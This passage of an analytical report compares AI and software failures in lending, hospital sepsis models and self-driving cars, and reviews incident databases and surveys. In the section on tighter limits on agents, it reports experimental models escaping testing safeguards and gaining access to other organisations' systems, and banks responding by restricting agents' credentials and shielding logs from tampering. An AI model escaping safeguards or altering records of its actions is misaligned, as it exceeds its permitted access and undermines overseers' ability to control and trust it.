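| Tool | Covered by the guidance? |
|---|---|
| Credit score from a machine-learning model | Yes, if it is complex enough to count as a model |
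| Language model that summarises applications | No |
| Agent that collects documents and makes offers | No |
| Spreadsheet that averages an applicant's income | No |

The guidance would therefore not cover a bank tool that spread an applicant's annual income evenly over the year, as Robodebt did, even if it caused large errors.

The Federal Reserve still expects a bank's general risk management and governance to determine the controls for the excluded systems, and lending law applies whatever software a bank uses. The guidance may also apply indirectly to some language models. If a language model reads bank statements and passes an income figure to a credit model, the credit model's testers have to consider the quality of its inputs, so they should check how often that figure is wrong. The guidance gives no reason for this check if a loan officer uses the figure to decide without a credit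 model.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several bankers thought traditional testing, which focuses on how inputs lead to outputs, could not continue unchanged as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more testing of results, more monitoring and firmer limits on what systems can do. Their views support writing different guidance for generative AI and agents, but US regulators have so far removed these systems from the old framework without providing a new one.

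In April the OCC said the regulators would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described the request as still only planned on 9 July. A request for information would only collect views, so new guidance would take longer.

### What UK firms report

The best recent source on AI in finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other businesses responded, and that 86% of them use AI. The figure was 75% in 2024, but the mix of firms and the questions have changed since then, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

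Only 105 of the firms completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. About 84 of these (80%) have deployed agents, all or nearly all for decision support. Agents can carry out actions within fixed rules at 46% of the firms, and 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions. About two firms (2%) have agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or plan to within the next year.

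These firms are therefore exposed mainly to agents that give bad advice, and much less to agents that send money. But an agent that recommends refusing a loan can still do serious harm if the loan officer nearly always agrees, as OQ's case showed for a credit score. The survey's categories describe the agents' formal authority, which may be less than their actual influence.

Suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that ten respondents accounted for 62% of the highly material systems, so the 53% may largely reflect how those ten firms buy software.

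Firms understand the AI systems they buy much less well than those they build. According to Lewis Silkin, a law firm, 77% rely on deep technical understanding for their own systems, but only 24% do for suppliers' systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts for highly material systems from suppliers. A contract may entitle a lender to compensation after a faulty update, but it won't help the lender notice that refusals have doubled.

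A firm doesn't need to understand a supplier's model deeply if it tests the results often enough. Of the full-survey firms, 94% have company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. Firms are better at checking a system before they start using it than afterwards, which leaves them poorly protected against a supplier's later changes.

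IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a more alarming survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Only 18% said their AI governance was fully operational and embedded, 42% lacked defined kill switches, and 92% reported at least one language model developed or operating outside formal governance. SAS and Microsoft, which took part in the research, sell software that could fill these gaps. Some of the figures are also less worrying than they seem. For example, only 19% of the banks monitor drift in real time, but a mortgage lender whose borrowers take months to default may lose little by checking once a week.

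The 92% is harder to dismiss. It could include a harmless experiment at each bank, but a bank cannot know that an experiment is harmless if nobody has examined it. The figure does not necessarily contradict the UK's 94% with company-wide policies, principles or standards, because staff can ignore a policy even if it covers every language model.

### The risks firms worry about

Legal 500 lists the UK firms' main perceived risks as data protection and security, dependence on suppliers, and generative AI, whose risks include both inaccurate outputs and data leaks. Neither wrong outputs nor lost oversight ranks at the top on its own. When asked about danger to the financial system as a whole, the firms put AI's amplification of cyber risk first. DIGIT reports that 57% see large-scale exploitation of AI-related cyber threats as a high or severe risk today, and 80% expect it to be one over the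 next one to three years.

This ranking depends on who answered. A bank faces regulators, lawsuits and newspaper stories if it loses customers' data, but it may never find out that it wrongly refused 500 creditworthy applicants. Refused applicants would probably rank wrong scores much higher.

The categories also overlap with the two hazards. A supplier's unannounced update is a supplier risk, but it does harm by producing wrong outputs that the bank does not notice. The survey therefore shows that banks worry about more than accuracy, but not how much harm comes from inaccuracy or poor oversight.

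### What the regulator found inside firms

On 19 October, a week before the survey, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on the regulator's supervision, its contacts with industry and firms that test AI with its help. The FCA has not written new rules for AI and expects firms to apply the existing ones.

Many of the failings concern oversight. According to the National Law Review's summary of the findings, some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so nobody had a clear way to challenge a decision or escalate a concern when risks emerged. Others accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. One firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when the supplier retired the model. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds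 that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

The FCA also doubts that human review can fix every problem. It warned that reviewers can give a firm false comfort while a faulty model stays in use, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) concludes that a firm whose staff keep catching the same problem should consider changing the model or how it uses the model.

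Some firms also overstated what their AI could do or assumed that customers would understand its answers. By contrast, one firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

The FCA did not publish how many firms had each failing or how much money customers lost. Firms that ask a regulator to help test their AI are probably more careful than average, but supervisors tend to look hardest at firms with problems. It is therefore hard to tell which way the examples are skewed. Incident reports may provide better figures. According to Legal 500, the FCA says its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-miss reports would be especially useful because they would include faults that good oversight stopped in time.

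The FCA suggests that firms negotiate for advance notice of changes to a supplier's model and plan how they would leave the supplier. But participants in the Bank of England's roundtables expected switching suppliers to become harder once agents built on a supplier's models were part of a firm's main business processes.

### Zillow and Knight Capital

Two well-documented losses outside banking show that these hazards can work in different ways. The property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 after misjudging home prices. The stock-trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a badly installed software update.

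Zillow bought homes to repair and resell, and used forecasts of their resale prices to decide what to offer. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November it announced it would close the business, and it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

Forecasts matter a great deal in this business because margins are thin. Suppose a company pays $400,000 for a home, spends $20,000 on repairs and fees, and expects to sell it for $430,000, making a $10,000 profit. If the forecast is 5% too high, the home sells for about $409,500 and the company loses about $10,500.

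Because owners choose whether to sell, the company ends up with more of the homes it overvalued, even if its forecasts are right on average. An owner who receives an offer $20,000 too high is likely to accept, and one who receives an offer $20,000 too low is likely to refuse. If the company bought homes at random, errors in both directions would partly cancel out. A market slowdown makes this worse, because many forecasts are then too high at the same time.

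Zillow's buying decisions mattered as well as its forecasts. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had made some offers above what its algorithms and analysts thought the homes were worth, because it wanted to buy more of them. It was also buying three times as many homes as it sold, so it could not yet check most of the forecasts behind its recent purchases against actual sale prices. A more cautious company with the same forecasts could have bought fewer homes until it had enough sales to check them.

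Knight's system, which was not AI, split customers' orders and sent them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order. A technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, which still contained an old, unused function. The new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders without registering that they had already been filled.

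In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than four million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the problem, but the firm had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. The account that took the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it.

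The orders were wrong outputs, so a perfect update would have prevented the loss. A second person checking the installation would also have prevented it, but the SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. The time taken to discover the problem mattered even more. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so if it had built up evenly, stopping the software after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. The actual loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

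Better forecasts would have helped Zillow most, whereas Knight needed a working limit and a quick way to stop. A stop button alone would not have solved Zillow's problem, because the company would still have owned thousands of overpriced homes. Two cases cannot establish which kind of failure is more common, but they suggest that the most useful safeguard depends on how fast a system acts and whether its actions can be reversed. An AI agent that sends payments is more like Knight's software than Zillow's forecasts, even though Knight's software did no learning.

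The current US guidance on models would probably not have covered Knight's software either, because the software followed fixed rules. A bank that examines only the tools it classifies as models could miss a similar failure.

Both companies also lost their own money, which gave them a strong reason to look for the fault, and one learned of its loss within minutes, the other within months. A lender that wrongly refuses applicants has much weaker evidence of its mistake, because most of the harm falls on people who never become its customers.

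### Earnest and untested models

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest reached a $2.5 million settlement with Massachusetts over harm of this less visible kind. The state's Attorney General alleged that one of Earnest's models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at the college each applicant had attended. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and that it had not tested its models for such effects. Because the case was settled, these allegations were not proven in court.

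The alleged fault was mainly unfairness rather than inaccuracy. A college's default rate may well help predict whether its former students repay, so using it could make a model more accurate on average. But it also lowers a reliable borrower's score because of other people's defaults, and if colleges with high default rates have more Black students, it lowers Black applicants' scores more often. A lender that measured only accuracy could have seen this variable as an improvement.

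Testing for unequal effects can show whether a lender could narrow a gap in approval rates without many more defaults. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. It removes the college default rate from its model, retrains it, and approves 59% and 54%, while the share of its loans that default rises from 4.0% to 4.1%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5, which the lender would not have known was possible without running the comparison. A lender might instead find that removing the variable changes little, because other data carry the same information.

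The lack of testing therefore seems more central to the case than any one model's output. Testing alone would not have been enough, since someone also had to act on the results. The rule about immigration status is the clearest example, because a person could have seen what it did just by reading it.

One settlement is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Regulators can more easily prove that a lender has no record of a test than that a score treated a particular applicant unfairly. Enforcement cases may therefore make poor oversight look more important than it is relative to wrong outputs.

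### Tighter limits on agents

Some US banks have begun to tighten controls on their AI agents. In the summer of 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped testing safeguards and gained access to systems at several organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized banks had responded by setting up internal teams to examine their own systems.

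Banks are separating AI agents from critical systems, giving them fewer credentials and limiting how long they can work. They are also keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did. Some are preparing backup plans to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* describes banks treating agents more like employees, with defined permissions and a record of whether a person approved each action.

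Such incidents had not affected any bank, according to the same story, which relies on unnamed banking and industry sources. The new limits are therefore a precaution and don't show that agents have already cost banks money. They are still sensible, because the burden they impose is modest compared with the damage an agent with a bank's credentials could do.

A more accurate model would still need these limits. The models in the incidents were dangerous partly because they could find more ways past their restrictions than a weaker agent would have. Naresh Raheja, a former OCC official who now works on AI risk, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal, and that banks are therefore putting much more emphasis on monitoring them in use.

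The April guidance does not cover these agents, so the banks are tightening their controls without detailed instructions from their regulators. Large banks can do this because they already employ people who manage passwords, test software and investigate failures. A small lender that buys an agent from a supplier may have nobody to do that work, and would then depend largely on the limits the supplier chose.

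## Safety decisions in medicine and road transport

Physical harm is often irreversible. A lender can compensate someone it wrongly refused, and Zillow could sell the homes it had overpaid for at a loss, but if a patient dies because nobody treated an infection in time, correcting the fault can only help later patients.

There is also less time to act on the road. A doctor may have hours to respond to a warning, while a car's software may have one or two seconds. Hospital staff can often check an output before it does harm, but nobody can do this in a driverless car, so the company that runs it can usually act only after a crash, to prevent the next one.

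Physical accidents leave unusually good evidence of their causes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and publishes the probable cause and any contributing factors. Medicine has no comparable board for AI errors, so the best evidence comes from studies of how well the models predict.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

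*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports how the model performed on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Only 183 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

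Epic had reported that its model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, while the Michigan researchers found 63%. Guessing would achieve 50%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's evaluation could therefore count the model as predicting sepsis that a doctor had already recognised.

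The problem began with the model's poor predictions and continued because hospitals relied on Epic's figure. Any hospital could have tested the model by comparing its patients' past scores with their outcomes.

None of this shows how many patients the model harmed. Doctors also diagnose sepsis without it, so a case the model misses leads to harm mainly when staff are reassured by the lack of an alert. False alerts do harm when they draw staff away from sicker patients or lead them to ignore later alerts.

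### The replacement model

Epic released a second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hospitals can train this version on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. It beat the first version at every site. The table shows how it performed when each site set its alert cutoff to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

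| Health system | Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher | Cutoff score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The cutoffs matter most for oversight, because no supplier could choose one that suited both Michigan and Emory. If Michigan copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, even with the software working as designed.

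The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score, because it is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model would have flagged only about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis there. Doctors may have recognised many of the others without it.

Most alerts were still false, but the improvement was large. Epic's own figures for the new version (83% to 86%) were close to the independent ones. The study was not designed to test whether the new version saves lives.

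Many hospitals have not benefited from the new version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. The Michigan results had been public for four years by then. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) had also found that the first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

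Some of these organisations may have had good reasons to wait. Retraining a model takes skilled staff, and the first version's results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results ranging from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%. But an organisation that had never tested the model could not know where in that range its own results fell. These organisations already had access to a more accurate model and still had to decide whether to switch.

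### How many hospitals test their models

About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to a study in *Health Affairs* reported by the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models. Testing has since become more common, and in 2024 about 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked most or all of their models for accuracy.

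A small hospital may struggle to test a model. Suppose it treats 2,000 patients a year, of whom 60 develop sepsis, and the model catches 36 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 71%. The hospital would need several years of data to be more certain, by which time Epic might have changed the model again. Small hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their results, but the differences between the four health systems show why the hospitals would need to be similar.

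### ECRI's ranking

ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, ranks misuse of AI chatbots first in its annual list, *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026). AI also came first the year before, according to ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*.

ECRI's staff nominate hazards based on incident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research and thousands of problem reports. Its specialists and outside advisers then choose ten. Every hazard they choose must be at least partly preventable. They also consider how severe, frequent and widespread each hazard is, how hard it is to notice and how much publicity it may attract, and any one of these five criteria can be enough to include it.

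ECRI says the list reflects its judgement about what needs attention now, not necessarily the most frequent or severe problems. So although chatbots rank first, they don't necessarily injure more patients than the fifth-ranked hazard, connecting a tube to the wrong patient line, which has killed people.

The chatbot entry also combines wrong outputs with poor control over their use. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a chatbot that wrongly approved placing an electrode used in surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns. A more accurate chatbot would have given safer advice, and a hospital could have stopped staff from using a general chatbot for this purpose. Hospitals have no such control over patients who ask a chatbot at home.

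ECRI tested only general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, not products designed for health care, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. Chatbots' first place on the list is therefore weak evidence about the hazards of a sepsis model or a specialised medical assistant.

The second hazard on the list is being unprepared for a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient records. This is an organisational failure, and it affects how safely a hospital can respond to a bad AI output, because a hospital whose staff can't work without a system will hesitate to switch it off. ECRI recommends AI governance committees, staff training and regular audits, but it considers it better to eliminate a hazard through design than to train people to watch for it.

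### The last six seconds before the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and tests found drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded.

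| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, changing several times | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
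| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

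The car could have stopped if the software had predicted her path 2.6 seconds before impact and braked immediately. It was then nearly 50 metres from the point of impact, and at about 45 mph it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only about 20 metres away.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. If full braking could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake fully to reduce the speed of impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

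The operator was the remaining safeguard and had to notice the danger herself. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The street was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

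### Uber's safety management

Uber's self-driving car division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager working only on safety. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company trained operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks but did not design its software to account for them.

In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It said a new tablet made the work simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, used two at the time, according to Fortune (2019).

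The company banned its operators from using phones and filmed them as they drove, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash before it happened. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and attention tends to lapse on long, uneventful drives.

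Better software would also have prevented the death. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, as Fortune reported. The company also brought back the second operator, started monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. These three measures added protection against future errors, including any made by the revised software.

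### Cruise's crash and its disclosures

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of collision had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. Another driver's mistake led to the initial impact, but a wrong output from Cruise's software caused the dragging.

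Cruise's disclosures to regulators were a separate failure. Staff met regulators the next day and showed some of them a video, but did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff had expected regulators to see it in the video, but connection problems interrupted playback in some meetings. The firm found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them.

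California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they responded to collisions. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

Full disclosure could have helped regulators decide sooner whether other cars with the same software should stay on the road, although it would have come too late for the woman the car had dragged. Cruise's cars kept driving in San Francisco for about three weeks after the crash. As in Robodebt, the organisation knew about the problem, but the people who could have stopped the system lacked the information.

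### Waymo's average and the closed freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the strongest evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

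Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone. There is much less evidence on deaths, because they are rare. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would barely have shown that its death rate was lower than average.

A good average can also hide poor performance in one setting. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, 95 on city streets and five on freeways. A driverless fleet with eight crashes on city streets and ten on freeways would have 82% fewer overall, but twice as many on freeways. Waymo's freeway record may be much better than in this invented example, but its overall figure alone cannot show that.

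On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

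These events would not change the 82% figure, because it counts injury crashes and nobody was hurt. California acted on the hazard before it led to harm, which was reasonable because a car that drives into a closure could hit a road worker. Waiting for enough injuries to produce a reliable statistic would have meant allowing the harm the state was trying to prevent.

Cars in a fleet also share software, so one mistake can recur wherever the same situation arises. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, after their software mispredicted how it would move. A second human driver might have made a different choice. But a single software update can correct a mistake across the whole fleet, which is not possible with human drivers.

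Recalls are an ambiguous sign of how safe a company's cars are. Carscoops reported in November 2026 that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet. A recall shows that the software or the car had a fault, but also that the company or a regulator noticed it. A company with no recalls might have better cars, or it might not be looking for faults.

As with the lender's credit model, the better a system performs on average, the more important it is to notice a bad update quickly. By Waymo's figures, an update that made its cars only as safe as human drivers would give them more than five times as many injury crashes as they have now.

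### What investigators call the cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

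In its findings, the NTSB discusses the software's failure to recognise Herzberg as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and managed, but it does not list the failure as a separate factor in its statement of probable cause. An experimental system will make mistakes, so the investigators concentrated on the safeguards that should have stopped a mistake from killing someone.

The operator had the same role as the reviewer in loan decisions. Her failure was one of review, not an inaccurate output or, by itself, a failure of organisational oversight, although Uber had made it more likely by leaving her alone and rarely checking on her. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This resembles Green's warning that organisations can use human oversight to shift blame onto the person who was supposed to catch the error.

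All six of the NTSB's recommendations concern safety management or the oversight of testing, and none is about improving pedestrian recognition. This only partly supports the view that organisational failures deserved the most attention, because Uber had changed its software before the recommendations came out.

The label "probable cause" does not show which failure mattered most. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or made the crash less severe, and software that predicted Herzberg's path could also have prevented it. The NTSB's statement explains one crash, not how often each failure occurs elsewhere. The Cruise investigations don't show which failure mattered most either, since Exponent examined the crash, Quinn Emanuel mainly examined the disclosures, and neither ranked the failures.

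The probable cause in Tempe also depended on how Uber ran its tests. Waymo's driverless cars have no operator to blame, so if one made the same mistake, investigators would have to look for the cause in the software or in the company's decision to put it on the road.

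## What incident records, surveys and expert panels show

Incident databases, business surveys and expert panels cover many companies, unlike the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash, which covers one. Wrong output usually ranks above lost oversight in these sources, but it is much easier to report, and some of the sources have no category for lost oversight.

### How incidents reach the database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors decide whether to include it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. These were based on 4,743 reports, mainly from news and trade media. Most contributors had submitted one report, but a handful had submitted hundreds.

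This process favours events that a journalist can see and describe, such as a helpline chatbot telling people with eating disorders to diet, which made the news and entered the database. If a supplier's update caused a lender's refusals to rise for four months, the problem would not make the news until somebody noticed it. The editors have tried to learn more about causes by collecting public responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues report responses for only 5.8% of new incidents since that effort began.

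The count is also a poor measure of how much harm each incident did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled whether one failure that harms many people should count as one incident or many. The debts Robodebt raised against 433,000 people could be a single entry, and so could one fake video of a politician. A database like this therefore comes closest to measuring the frequency of incidents that became public.

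### What the MIT tracker can classify

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a language model to sort the database's incidents into 24 kinds of risk. The AI Incident Database displays results for 988 incidents. The five largest categories are:

| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 20% |
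| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 | 12% |
| False or misleading information | 105 | 11% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 84 | 9% |

"Lack of capability or robustness" means that a system failed to perform reliably. This category and false information are the closest matches to inaccurate output, and together they make up 36% of the incidents.

No category covers an organisation that has lost track of its own system. The closest is "governance failure", which is defined mainly as regulation and oversight not keeping pace with AI development. It belongs to one of two broad groups that together contain at most 40 of the 988 incidents, including those involving job losses, environmental damage and overreliance on AI. A separate category, for systems that people cannot understand well enough to correct, contains at most eight.

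The method partly explains these low numbers. The language model can assign only one category to each incident, so if a faulty credit-scoring system ran for a year because nobody was monitoring it, the model would probably classify the incident as a lack of capability.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. This does not show that AI systems have failed less often, because fraud and false information have grown, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. For example, if capability failures rose from 50 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 200, their share would fall from 50% to 30%. According to the repository, reporting is voluntary and trends in the data are only indicative.

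### A review of 133 incidents

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 incidents added to the same database between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain problems for seven (5%). The other six categories, which include bias and drift, made up the remaining nine.

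Misuse includes deepfakes and disinformation, which have little to do with decisions at a bank or hospital. Without misuse, unreliable outputs would make up 36 of the remaining 52 incidents, or 69%. But Huwyler also counts "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval, as misuse. An unapproved chatbot in a loan department is a clear case of lost oversight, so excluding the whole category would remove some of the evidence for that hazard. Huwyler does not report how many of the 81 misuse cases involved shadow AI.

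Huwyler attributes the low counts for bias and drift to underreporting, because companies often keep such failures internal. That is plausible, since drift leaves no single event to report. The paper is also inconsistent, as its methods section lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, which does not match the counts above.

### How well two experts agreed on severity

Incident counts would be more useful if each incident came with a reliable estimate of its harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of whether people can provide such estimates. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read reports on ten incidents and rated each incident on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, which is "fair" on the usual scale for this measure.

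The measure is quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the reviewers' disagreement with the amount that would arise if their ratings matched only by chance:

kappa = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. "Quadratic" means each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. The score of 0.31 means the reviewers' weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce.

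The low score may partly reflect the task and the small sample of ten incidents. If most of the 100 ratings were "no harm", the reviewers would often agree by chance, and a few large disagreements would lower the score sharply. Still, adding up severity ratings that two informed readers assign so differently is not a sound way to rank hazards. Several language models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but the reviewers had matched each other poorly on severity.

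The reviewers also relied only on the reports in the database, so they could agree with one another and still miss facts the journalists did not know, such as a company having ignored an internal warning.

### Surveys of organisations

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes a survey of about 500 organisations, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. Of these, 74% considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% considered cybersecurity one. In a sample this size, the two-point gap could easily be chance.

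The 74% does not show that respondents worry more about inaccuracy than about lost oversight. The risks McKinsey names in its findings are inaccuracy, cybersecurity, intellectual property infringement and personal privacy. It scores governance separately, by how well an organisation does it. A company that does not know what its AI agents are doing would therefore get a low governance score, but the lack of oversight would not appear among its risks.

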